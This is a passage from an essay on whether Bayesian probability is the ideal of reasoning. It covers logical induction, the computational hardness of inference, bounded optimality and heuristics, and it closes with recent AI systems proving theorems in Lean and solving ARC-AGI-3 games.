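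Kevin Van Horn, a computer scientist who defends Jaynes, has tried to put the connection with logic on firmer ground. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, acknowledges that people have long argued over the assumptions of Cox's theorem. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, replaces them with four simpler ones:

- Logically equivalent statements are equally plausible.
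- Defining a new symbol doesn't change the plausibility of statements that don't use it.
- Adding irrelevant information changes nothing.
- If A implies B but B doesn't imply A, then A is less plausible than B.

He doesn't assume that plausibility is a number, which was the easiest assumption of Cox's theorem to reject. He proves that it must nevertheless behave like one, and that the probability of A given a premise X is

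$$P(A\mid X)=\frac{\text{number of ways to make both } A \text{ and } X \text{ true}}{\text{number of ways to make } X \text{ true}}.$$

For example, if all we know is "p or q", there are three ways for this to be true, and p is true in two of them, so p has a probability of 2/3.

The theorem covers finite problems, where a statement about everything is a long series of statements joined by "and". Its results depend heavily on the premise. Suppose there are three ravens, each of which is black or not, and no other information. After two black ravens, the third can still be either, so the probability that it is black is 1/2, the same as before any ravens were seen. If the premise also includes "if law L holds, then all three ravens are black", there is one possible case in which L holds and eight in which it doesn't. The probability that the third raven is black then starts at 5/9, rises to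 3/5 after one black raven, and reaches 2/3 after two. The reasoner can now learn from experience, but only because someone thought of the law and wrote it into the premise.

Van Horn says that everything relevant has to go into the premise, but leaves open whether people can always express it there. Norton objects that the assumptions of any proof of this type must be at least as strong as its conclusion, so one might as well assume the conclusion. This objection seems too harsh, since it applies to every valid proof, and people can find simple assumptions more obvious than what follows from them.

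Van Horn also replied directly to Chapman in July 2017. He agreed that probability theory doesn't extend predicate logic, and that Jaynes, who didn't know much mathematical logic, hadn't correctly identified which logic it does extend. But he didn't think this damaged the case for probability as the logic of uncertainty. In his view, people use predicate logic to build models of the world and probability to reason about which model is right. This is a good answer to the claim that probability can't cope with relationships, but it puts the building of models outside probability theory, which is a concession on the point that matters most to Chapman. *Probability Does Extend Logic* agrees that models are created, not derived, and Jaynes himself thought that conceiving the right hypothesis took more than mathematical skill.

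### Starting with every hypothesis

A defender of the law view can answer most of these objections with the universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis. If the world is computable, a reasoner who starts with this prior needs no catch-all and never has to revise beliefs because of a new idea. The law that all ravens are black has a short program, so it starts with a positive probability and can become nearly certain.

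The universal prior penalizes hypotheses about individual grains of sand. A program that attributes a mood to one particular grain must specify that grain, and picking one out of 10^19 takes about 63 bits. Each of these hypotheses therefore starts out roughly 10^19 times less likely than a similar one that doesn't single out a grain. The reasoner doesn't have to know in advance that sand is irrelevant to mood. This is an achievement, because part of what Chapman calls background understanding now follows from one general rule.

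Other parts of the formulation are still left to the user. Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of symbols, and the user has to decide what to record in it. A psychiatric hospital's records consist largely of diagnoses doctors have already learned to make and treatments they have already thought of trying. In principle, one could record everything with cameras and instruments, but people would still have to choose the instruments. The choice of programming language is also a choice of vocabulary, since it determines which hypotheses are short. This choice matters less as the predictor gets more data, but it still matters to a researcher who has only a hundred molecules to learn from.

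A program could also predict the records perfectly without answering the question. It might be billions of bits long and contain nothing that anyone could recognise as the cause of manic depression. A doctor could still use it to predict what would happen if a patient took lithium, but would have to think of lithium first. AIXI would consider every action available to it, but these would include giving lithium only if its designers had given it a set of actions that allowed this.

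So the universal prior solves the problem of the missing hypothesis only for a reasoner who can run every program. Any other reasoner still has to find the right hypothesis, just as a researcher with a list of all possible books would still have to find the one that correctly explains manic depression. The universal prior is much better than such a list, because it ranks the hypotheses and the evidence eliminates the wrong ones. But it ranks them by length, and there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits alone. The prior gives some weight to programs that describe a molecule by the distances to its surface, but Chapman's team had no way to search all the programs for them and needed Jain to think of that description.

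## Reasoning with limited computing power

Nobody could have searched every program for a good description of a molecule, and people face the same difficulty with much smaller tasks. One response is to keep the ideal reasoner and treat real reasoners as poor imitations of it. Another is to revise the ideal so that it describes the best reasoning possible with limited time and memory. The revision has to start with mathematics, because an ideal Bayesian is assumed to know every mathematical truth already.

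### A far digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. By the probability axioms, if A logically implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the claim is true, it is a logical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the claim as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, they must give it a probability of zero. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience.

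Someone who hasn't calculated the digit could sensibly give a 10% probability to its being a 7, but the Dutch book argument implies that this is irrational. Suppose they pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and the seller has already worked out that it is a 4. They are certain to lose the 10 cents, because it is logically impossible for the ticket to pay. To be safe from every such seller, they would have to know every logical fact.

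The assumption of logical omniscience also leaves out much of what scientists do. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915 Einstein calculated, without any new observations, that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. An ideal Bayesian would have learned nothing from the calculation because it would already have known the result.

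Unlike an omniscient reasoner, one with limited computing power has to decide what to think about. In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) quotes Turing's remark that the choice among permitted logical steps separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both are sound. A waiter with three dishes who learns where two of them go will infer where the third goes. He could also validly infer that either the third customer ordered the soup or the moon is made of cheese. Icard proposes judging an inference by whether it helps the reasoner achieve its goals.

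### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the Dutch book argument's demand with a weaker one. A reasoner may lose money to someone who happens to know more mathematics, but no efficient method should be able to make money from the reasoner for ever. They describe this as a market with three parts:

- Each day the reasoner posts prices for statements in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a belief of 10%.
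- A slow process of proof adds a few theorems each day to a list that everyone can see.
- Traders are programs that look at the past and current prices and decide what to buy and sell. On day $n$, a trader may use only a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Many of the statements may stay unproved for years, so the definition needs a way to value a trader's shares in the meantime. Let $W$ be any way of calling statements true or false that agrees with the theorems proved so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If $T_i$ is the trade made on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, then $W(T_1+\cdots+T_n)$ is what the trader's holdings are worth on day $n$ according to $W$. A trader exploits the market if the set

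$$\{\,W(T_1+\cdots+T_n)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W \text{ agrees with the theorems proved by day } n\,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In the words of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the possible values of the holdings are "unboundedly high over time, without being unboundedly low". A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

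Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a few dollars until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. If "A or B" is a theorem, ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 and must be worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B has a proof.

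Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices for any process of proof. For a single trader, the program looks for prices at which that trader would not trade. To handle many traders, it combines them into one large trader, adding new ones each day, and sets prices for it in the same way.

The main obstacle is a statement such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". Traders should buy if the price is 40 cents, because the statement is then true, and sell if it is 60 cents, because it is then false. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no stable price, so the definition requires traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. There must then be a price at which they neither buy nor sell. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering at random.

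### What a logical inductor learns

The proof of each guarantee shows that a trader could profit if the prices lacked the guaranteed property. For instance, the price of each statement must eventually settle. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The settled prices also obey the probability axioms and give every theorem a probability of 1.

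A more useful guarantee is that a logical inductor can learn a pattern long before it can prove the individual cases. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to check its output on input $n$ is to run it, which might take $2^n$ days. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1, by day $n$, to the statement that the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in these statements at a low price and profit when the program finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

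A trader could run a program that calculates the $n$th digit of pi fairly quickly, so on day $n$ Garrabrant and colleagues instead ask about a digit whose position is given by the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. By day 4, the position is far too large to write out. If no efficient method can predict these digits, and a tenth of them are 7s, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. At 15 cents, a trader could sell a share in each new statement and pay out $1 on a tenth of them, for an average gain of 5 cents a share. The trader would have to let old bets settle before making too many new ones, to limit its possible losses. Once somebody calculates a digit, the price of the statement about it goes to $1 or to nothing.

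Logical inductors are also well calibrated in the long run, under some conditions, and have accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs. Their limiting beliefs predict at least as well as Solomonoff's universal prior, up to a constant. These properties all follow from one requirement, which Garrabrant and colleagues think captures part of what it means to reason well about mathematics.

They also call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The guarantees hold only from some day onwards, which may be extremely far off. The program finds each day's prices by exhaustive search, and even a hundred statements priced in whole cents have about 10^200 possible sets of prices. It also can't choose which questions to work on, so someone who urgently needs to know whether a bridge design is safe can't ask it to work on that question first.

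No program can have every property people might want in a reasoner. For example, they might want a reasoner that checks more and more cases of any true statement about all numbers to become certain of that statement in the limit. They might also want its beliefs to be logically consistent in the limit. No computable method can do both.

Logical induction shows that a reasoner can meet an exact standard without being logically omniscient. This removes one unrealistic assumption about computing power, but logical induction still sets no limit on how much computation the reasoner can use.

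### Three hundred yes-or-no facts

Bayesian reasoning can take too long even when there is no mathematics to discover. If a hundred guests could each sit at any of three tables, there are 300 yes-or-no facts about who sits where. Listing a probability for every combination of answers would take about 2 × 10^90 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A Bayesian network in which each fact has at most three direct influences needs at most 2,400 numbers. These are easy to store, but using them to answer a question can still be very hard.

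Suppose the host seats each guest at random. The network has an item for each guest's table, a fact for whether each hostile pair sits apart, and a chain of further facts that combine these into "no hostile pair shares a table". The network's probability tables are all small. The final fact has a probability above zero only if some seating plan works, so a program that always calculated this probability quickly would also solve the seating problem quickly. In 1990 Gregory Cooper used an argument of this kind to prove that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard.

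Random sampling can approximate some probabilities, but it may fail for the probabilities given evidence that Bayesian updating requires. The host could simulate 10,000 random seatings and count how many work. This usually estimates the share of seatings that work to within about one percentage point, though the estimate will probably be zero whether or not a plan exists. To estimate the chance that Ann is at the first table given that no hostile pair shares one, the host has to discard every simulated seating that puts a hostile pair together, and may have none left.

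In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that this difficulty isn't limited to simulation. Suppose a fast program could estimate any such conditional probability to within 0.1. The host could use it to find a seating plan:

1. Ask for the probability of Ann being at each table, given that no hostile pair shares one.
2. Seat her at the table with the highest estimate. If any plan works, at least one table has a true probability of a third or more, so its estimate is at least 0.23. A table with no chance at all would get at most 0.1, so the host never picks one.
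3. Add Ann's seat to the evidence and move on to the next guest.

After at most 300 estimates, the host has a full plan and can check it. If the plan fails, no working plan exists. A fast approximation method would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Dagum and Luby's result for yes-or-no facts covers any fixed error below one half. An error of one half is the limit because always answering 50% is never off by more than that.

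If most experts are right that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, then no fast method approximates Bayesian inference in every network. This is awkward for strong Bayesianism, since reasoners who can't carry out the ideal calculation are supposed to approximate it. Each fast method works in some situations and fails in others, much as one would expect on the toolbox view. A defender of the law view can answer that the Bayesian result still determines which approximations are good. But a reasoner who can't calculate that result can't check an approximation against it, as with Savage's small worlds.

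### When inference is easy

These are results about the worst cases, and several assumptions make inference fast:

- **Facts in a chain.** If each of 300 facts depends only on the one before, working out the probability of the last one takes about 600 multiplications. The same method works when the influences branch like a tree.
- **Small clusters.** If the facts fall into overlapping clusters of at most ten, and the clusters connect like a tree, the work is roughly 300 × 2^10, or about 300,000 steps. With clusters of a hundred, it is hopeless again.
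- **Bell curves.** If every quantity follows a bell curve and depends on the others by simple addition, inference amounts to solving a set of linear equations. For 300 quantities this takes about 27 million steps, which a laptop does in well under a second.
- **No near-certainties.** Dagum and Luby later showed that sampling gives good approximations quickly if none of the network's probabilities is close to 0 or 1 and the reasoner has observed only a few facts. The seating network is full of zeros and ones.

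Good modellers often choose a description partly so that one of these assumptions holds. They risk believing an assumption because it is convenient, as Yudkowsky's mortgage trader did.

### The best program for a machine

The ideal calculation is often infeasible, so some researchers have asked what a limited machine should do instead. I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should take into account the time and effort that thinking requires. But working out which lines of thought are worth that effort also takes time, and may be harder than the original problem.

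Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress by judging programs instead of individual decisions. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program that its machine can run. Let $M$ be the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of all programs that can run on it, $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments with a probability for each, and $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ the average utility that program $l$ achieves. Then the best program is

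$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

A perfectly rational agent would have to produce the best possible action at every moment, and usually no program can do that. If the standard is instead the best score that any existing program achieves, some program always meets it. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out is scored as having lost.

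They give an example in which a machine has three rules for choosing an action and must act when a signal arrives at a random moment in the next 10 seconds. The fast rule takes 2 seconds and gives an action worth 0.2, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. If the signal comes before any rule has finished, the machine gets nothing. Otherwise it uses the best action found so far.

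| Program | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

Neither of the best programs in the table includes the rule that gives the best answers, because that rule usually finishes too late. Russell and Subramanian applied the same method to a simulated machine that reads postcodes on letters and must sort each letter before the next arrives. They had 40 neural networks to choose from, and the slower networks were more accurate. At the most productive speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

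Finding the best program is itself a hard problem. With 40 networks, there are about 10^12 sequences worth considering. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval, one method can find the best sequence in about 64,000 steps. But for arbitrary patterns of deadlines, John Binder showed that any method limited to looking up the deadline's probabilities one at a time needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case.

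All of this applies to programs that only run ready-made rules in order. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must play the best tournament chess possible on that machine, but Russell and Subramanian could not yet say which. The definition moves the search for a good answer from the agent to its designer, who also has limited computing power.

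Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine on all sufficiently complex problems. This makes general results possible. For example, a designer who doesn't know when the deadline will fall can run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. If the deadline is at 5 seconds, the program designed for 8 is at least as good as any program designed for 5. Running the series through that program takes 15 seconds, or under 4 on a machine four times as fast. The same argument works for any deadline, so a designer who doesn't know the deadline needs a machine at most four times as fast to make up for it.

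### People as users of limited resources

Psychologists have used this idea to explain human behaviour. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their version resource-rational analysis. The researcher describes the problem people are solving, lists the mental operations they could plausibly use and the time and effort each takes, and works out which strategy best balances results against time and effort. The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match.

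One application is to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a starting number. Suppose someone's first guess is off by 64, each adjustment halves the error, and each unit of remaining error costs a penny. If the effort of each adjustment costs 5 pence, the total costs of making 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 adjustments are 64, 37, 26, 23 and 24 pence, so the person should stop after three and accept an error of 8. Doubling the cost of effort makes it best to stop after two, with an error of 16, while doubling only the cost of errors makes it best to stop after four, with an error of 4. A bias towards the starting number can therefore result from a sensible decision to stop thinking.

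Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested this prediction in 2018. In their estimation task, they controlled what participants knew and independently varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. Participants could spend as long as they liked on each estimate. In two experiments, people adjusted less from the starting number when the time penalty was high and more when the error penalty was high, whether they had come up with that number themselves or the researchers had supplied it.

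The result is good evidence that anchoring isn't just a fixed defect, but weaker evidence that people stop at the best point, since many poor strategies would also respond to penalties in the right direction. With this method, a researcher who can choose the mental operations and their penalties after seeing the data could also make almost any behaviour look optimal. Varying the penalties in an experiment, as Lieder and his colleagues did, is a good safeguard against this.

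Icard develops a related account in which people reason by drawing random samples from what they believe. Suppose one of two options is right with probability 0.7. Someone who always picks the more likely option is right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines a single outcome and acts on it is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Going with the majority of three samples raises this to about 61%. If each sample takes a second and acting takes another, deciding from one sample gives 0.29 right answers per second, and deciding from three gives 0.15. So a person with many small decisions to make may do best by thinking very little about each one.

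### When one reason beats three

Heuristics save effort, and they can also be more accurate than the methods people try to use instead. Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, points out that people choose between a heuristic and an ideal rule carried out badly, since they can never carry out the ideal rule perfectly.

Karlan's main example is Take the Best, a method Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed in 1991. Someone using it to compare two options looks for the most important reason that favours one of them, acts on that reason and ignores everything else. In the studies he cites, Take the Best outperformed six rival methods at predicting facts about cities, and it did better at medical diagnosis than methods that used more information.

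A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three clues each point to one of two shops as the more profitable. The first clue is right 75% of the time and the others 60% of the time, independently of one another. Someone who follows only the first clue is right 75% of the time. Someone who conscientiously considers all three, and goes with the majority, is right

$$0.75\times(1-0.4^2)+0.25\times0.6^2=0.72$$

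of the time. The ideal Bayesian also considers all three but weights them correctly. The first clue gives odds of 3 to 1, and the other two together give odds of only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so the Bayesian always ends up following the first clue. The heuristic matches the ideal here, and the careful but badly weighted method does worse.

The advantage depends on the clues. If the weaker two are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 80% of the time, while Take the Best is still right only 75%. Karlan accepts that heuristics depend on their surroundings in a way that ideal rules don't. He is also cautious about the recognition heuristic, by which people assume that the city they have heard of is the larger one. An early study reported that investors who bought shares in companies they recognised beat professional managers, but attempts to replicate it failed. Karlan thinks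 recognition is best seen as a way to guess when there is nothing better to go on.

So a heuristic can be a good way to reason, and we can use the probability calculation to work out when it is. The law view and the toolbox view are fairly compatible here. The person choosing between shops can use the heuristic without doing the calculation, but anyone who wants to know whether to trust it in a new town needs the calculation.

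### One machine in one setting

Bounded optimality is in some ways a better specification than AIXI. No program can compute AIXI's choices, while a bounded-optimal program runs on its machine by definition. The machine's limited memory also rules out Blockhead, the enormous lookup table. If a machine receives one yes-or-no signal per second and must answer each with yes or no, 8 megabytes can hold a table of answers for every history of up to 25 seconds. To do well for longer in a varied world, the program has to work out its answers instead of looking them all up.

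But the definition describes general intelligence only if someone supplies the right machine and the right environments. The best program for sorting letters is a sequence of networks that can only read postcodes, and the best program for a thermostat's chip probably just controls temperature. Changing the machine also changes which program is best. In the example with three rules, a machine twice as fast should finish with the slow rule, which gives an expected value of about 0.46. Russell and Subramanian hoped that good designs would stay much the same over a wide range of speeds, but they offered this as speculation.

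One could look for the best program across a very wide range of environments, but would then have to choose how to weight the environments and which utility function to use, as with AIXI. Bounded optimality, like ideal reasoning, is too strict a test of general intelligence, since people almost certainly don't run the best program that a human brain could run.

Bounded optimality is an exact standard, once the machine, environments and utility are fixed, for the people who build agents. It seems unlikely to specify general intelligence, because the generality has to come from the list of environments, which the definition leaves open.

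### Whether to study ideals at all

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Jennifer Carr (2022) defends studying unlimited reasoners, even if limited ones need their own standards. She argues that any claim about what someone ought to believe depends on a ranking of possibilities and on which circumstances we treat as fixed. She compares this to library rules. Readers should return books on time, but a reader who is an hour away from a library that closes in 20 minutes should return the book tomorrow and pay the fine. Both instructions come from the same rules, but the second treats the lateness as unavoidable. Similarly, people should never forget evidence, but if they do, their beliefs should fit what they remember.

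Carr mainly argues that only the top of the ranking is independent of convention and context. Below the top, we have to decide which human limits to treat as fixed. We excuse people for slow minds and small memories, but we call them irrational for being overconfident or biased. Carr can't find a principled line between them. Both kinds of limit are widespread, and people can reduce both with practice.

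She also describes an imaginary mathematician who infers in a single step from the axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, yet most of us would call it irrational. Carr argues that this is because communities need a small set of rules that everyone can check, so that people can trust one another's conclusions, and that many other small sets would have worked equally well. An ideal reasoner can use every valid rule and doesn't need such a convention.

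Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that there is a principled line. Cognitive scientists distinguish a mind's architecture, which stays constant over time and across tasks, from the beliefs and methods it contains. The architecture includes working memory capacity, for example, but not an inflated view of one's own driving. Thorstad proposes treating only the architecture as fixed, just as we treat people's strength as fixed when we ask what they ought to lift. The line may be blurry in places, but he points out that the same is true of most useful distinctions.

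This is close to Russell and Subramanian's division between the machine and the program, and it provides a reasonable choice of machine when their definition is applied to people. How to treat tools is less clear. A person with a notebook has the same working memory but can carry out much longer calculations. Whether the notebook is part of the machine seems to depend on why we are asking.

Other philosophers explain the examples without appealing to conventions that a community has agreed on. In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes holds that people should form a belief only if they can do so in a way that reliably gets the answer right. A being with unlimited powers should believe a very hard theorem because it can prove the theorem, while an ordinary person would only be guessing and so should suspend judgement. On this account, what each should believe depends on what each can reliably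 do.

Carr's defence gives strong Bayesianism less support than one might expect. She thinks the ideal is real and worth studying, but denies that getting closer to it is always an improvement. She thinks our ordinary standards forbid the leap to the four-squares theorem, even though the leap is closer to ideal reasoning than suspending judgement is. Someone who accepts her view can't assume that a method works to the extent that it approximates the Bayesian calculation.

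Thorstad also gives ideals some role. He thinks a theory of limited reasoning should start from a standard, such as having as many accurate beliefs as possible, and apply it directly to people as they are, without first describing a perfect thinker. If someone has a minute to judge how likely it is that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, both approaches can recommend answering 10%. Carr would add that this answer falls short of ideal rationality, whereas Thorstad is inclined to think that rationality requires nothing more.

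## What trained AI systems show

Russell and Subramanian left designers with the problem of finding a good program among the enormous number that a machine can hold. Developers of today's large AI systems mostly build a network with billions of adjustable numbers and let a training process search for values that work, rather than writing the program themselves.

### Two proofs

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ if $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that leave many small steps to the reader. Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, requires every step. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems. The model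 was general-purpose, and the researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, gave it only occasional instructions about what to prove next.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded once Peng moved them to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which. A later team of 1,000 agents had no such platform and finished in 28.7 hours, starting from a list of 60 statements to prove and some lemmas from the first attempt. Within ten minutes the lead agent set up a shared database to assign tasks. It soon postponed 47 statements that its helpers judged too hard and moved nearly all the agents to ten that looked feasible. One agent had put the chance of finishing the hardest part at under 1%. About 750 agents later proved that part by splitting it into 2,418 smaller problems, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic заставила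 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026).

These agents were checking a proof that people already had. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was a harder case because nobody had published a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported that an unreleased version of Claude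 tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related result.

Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Every step of the proof is written down and checked, but Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument.

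AI has done less well on a question about elliptic curves, which are equations of the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all of its infinitely many rational solutions. Since August, searches with AI have raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* points out that all the new curves come from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, thinks that settling this would take a new idea, and his colleague Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one. That was the position on 19 November, the day before the Riemann proof came out, so this limit on what AI can do may not be permanent.

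### Games without instructions

Mathematics may be a special case, because Lean gives an exact standard for whether a proof works and few problems outside mathematics and programming have one. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

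ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, tests something closer to Chapman's concern. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best player sets the baseline. If that player takes $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI takes $a$, the AI scores $(h/a)^2$ for the level, capped at 1. For example, an AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1% (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*).

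In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. One of them reached 97.1% on a familiar game with the help of software people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so at that time people were still supplying most of the formulation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in a standard setup that lets a model keep notes as it plays. A player who solved every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would get the same score.

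The same model scored 99.9% in another setup, which uses an adapter for its provider's own system, according to EconoTimes (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with an adapter. The gap between the two setups raises the question of what to count as part of the reasoner, as with a person who uses a notebook. In either setup, though, the model works out the rules and goals of games without being told them.

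### What the designers write down

The designers of a language model specify two things exactly. One is the architecture, the series of arithmetical operations that turns a piece of text into a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word). The operations use a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$, which start out random. The other is the training rule. In its simplest form, it shows the network some text, calculates the penalty $L$ for its predictions, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty:

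$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Here $\nabla L$ lists how fast the penalty rises with each parameter, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Training repeats this step many times. The penalty is usually $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next.

The code that defines and trains a language model can be short. nanoGPT, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, defines the network in about 300 lines and trains it in about 300 more. Training produces a list of 124 million numbers. Anyone can run the finished network, so it is a complete procedure, but nobody wrote down how it reasons, and reading the numbers doesn't reveal it.

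Researchers have worked out how some very small networks reason. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. They found that it turned each number into angles and combined them using trigonometric identities, though its designers had trained it only on sums and their answers. Researchers have explained only fragments of large models in this way.

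In a sense the training program determines the reasoning, because anyone who ran it again with the same data and the same random starting numbers would get essentially the same network. Shannon's search likewise determines the perfect move in every chess position. In both cases a short program determines a huge number of answers, but someone has to run it to find out what they are. Shannon could prove in advance that his program would play perfectly, but developers have to test a network to find out what it can do.

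Researchers developed even the training methods with little help from a general theory. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of three or more each year, mostly through many small improvements rather than rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

### What is left of Chapman's argument

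In 2013 Chapman pointed out that nobody knew how people figure things out, and that formal methods worked only after a person had done most of the figuring out. A natural conclusion was that machines would not be able to figure things out until somebody explained how people do it. Jaynes had drawn a similar conclusion from von Neumann's talk.

The lack of a theory of some ability is now only weak evidence that the ability can't be built. We still don't know what thinking consists of, yet people have built machines that prove famous theorems and work out the rules of strange games. Evolution had already produced one broad ability without a theory, but it took a very long time and nobody could repeat it. Training has turned the same kind of blind search into an engineering method. Experts' expectations weren't a much better guide to what AI could do. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician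 Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Chapman's claim that no simple formula would explain how people figure things out has survived much better. No such formula has turned up inside trained networks, whose abilities are spread over billions of parameters learned from an enormous record of human work. One could fairly say that "all of human intellectual effort" went into the training data.

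His point about formulation now needs qualifying. The lead agent in the second Fermat run decided how to divide the work, and its helpers invented thousands of subproblems. But people had given them the 60 statements and the definitions, and a person chose the approach in the Riemann proof. It is less clear how much of the conceptual work AI now does. The mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, thought OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement mostly combined things people had already toyed with. His first impression of the Riemann proof was that it was quite different.

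### How learning to predict can produce Bayesian updating

Defenders of the law view argue that training works because learning to predict well across many different tasks pushes a network towards Bayesian inference, even if the training never explicitly refers to it.

Suppose that half of all coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The network predicts each toss of one coin and then sees the result. After a series of tosses, it gets a new coin. Nobody tells it that there are two types.

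1. Among 1,000 coins, 500 belong to each type. The first toss is heads for 400 of the first type and 100 of the second.
2. Of those 500 coins, 320 of the first type and 20 of the second land heads again. So after one head, the next toss is heads in 340 cases out of 500, or 68%.
3. The logarithmic penalty is lowest, on average, if the network predicts heads with the true frequency. Predicting 68% costs 0.904 bits per toss, while 50% costs 1 bit and 80% costs 0.962. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards 68%.
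4. A Bayesian who knows about the two types gets the same number. After one head the odds are 4 to 1 for the first type, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

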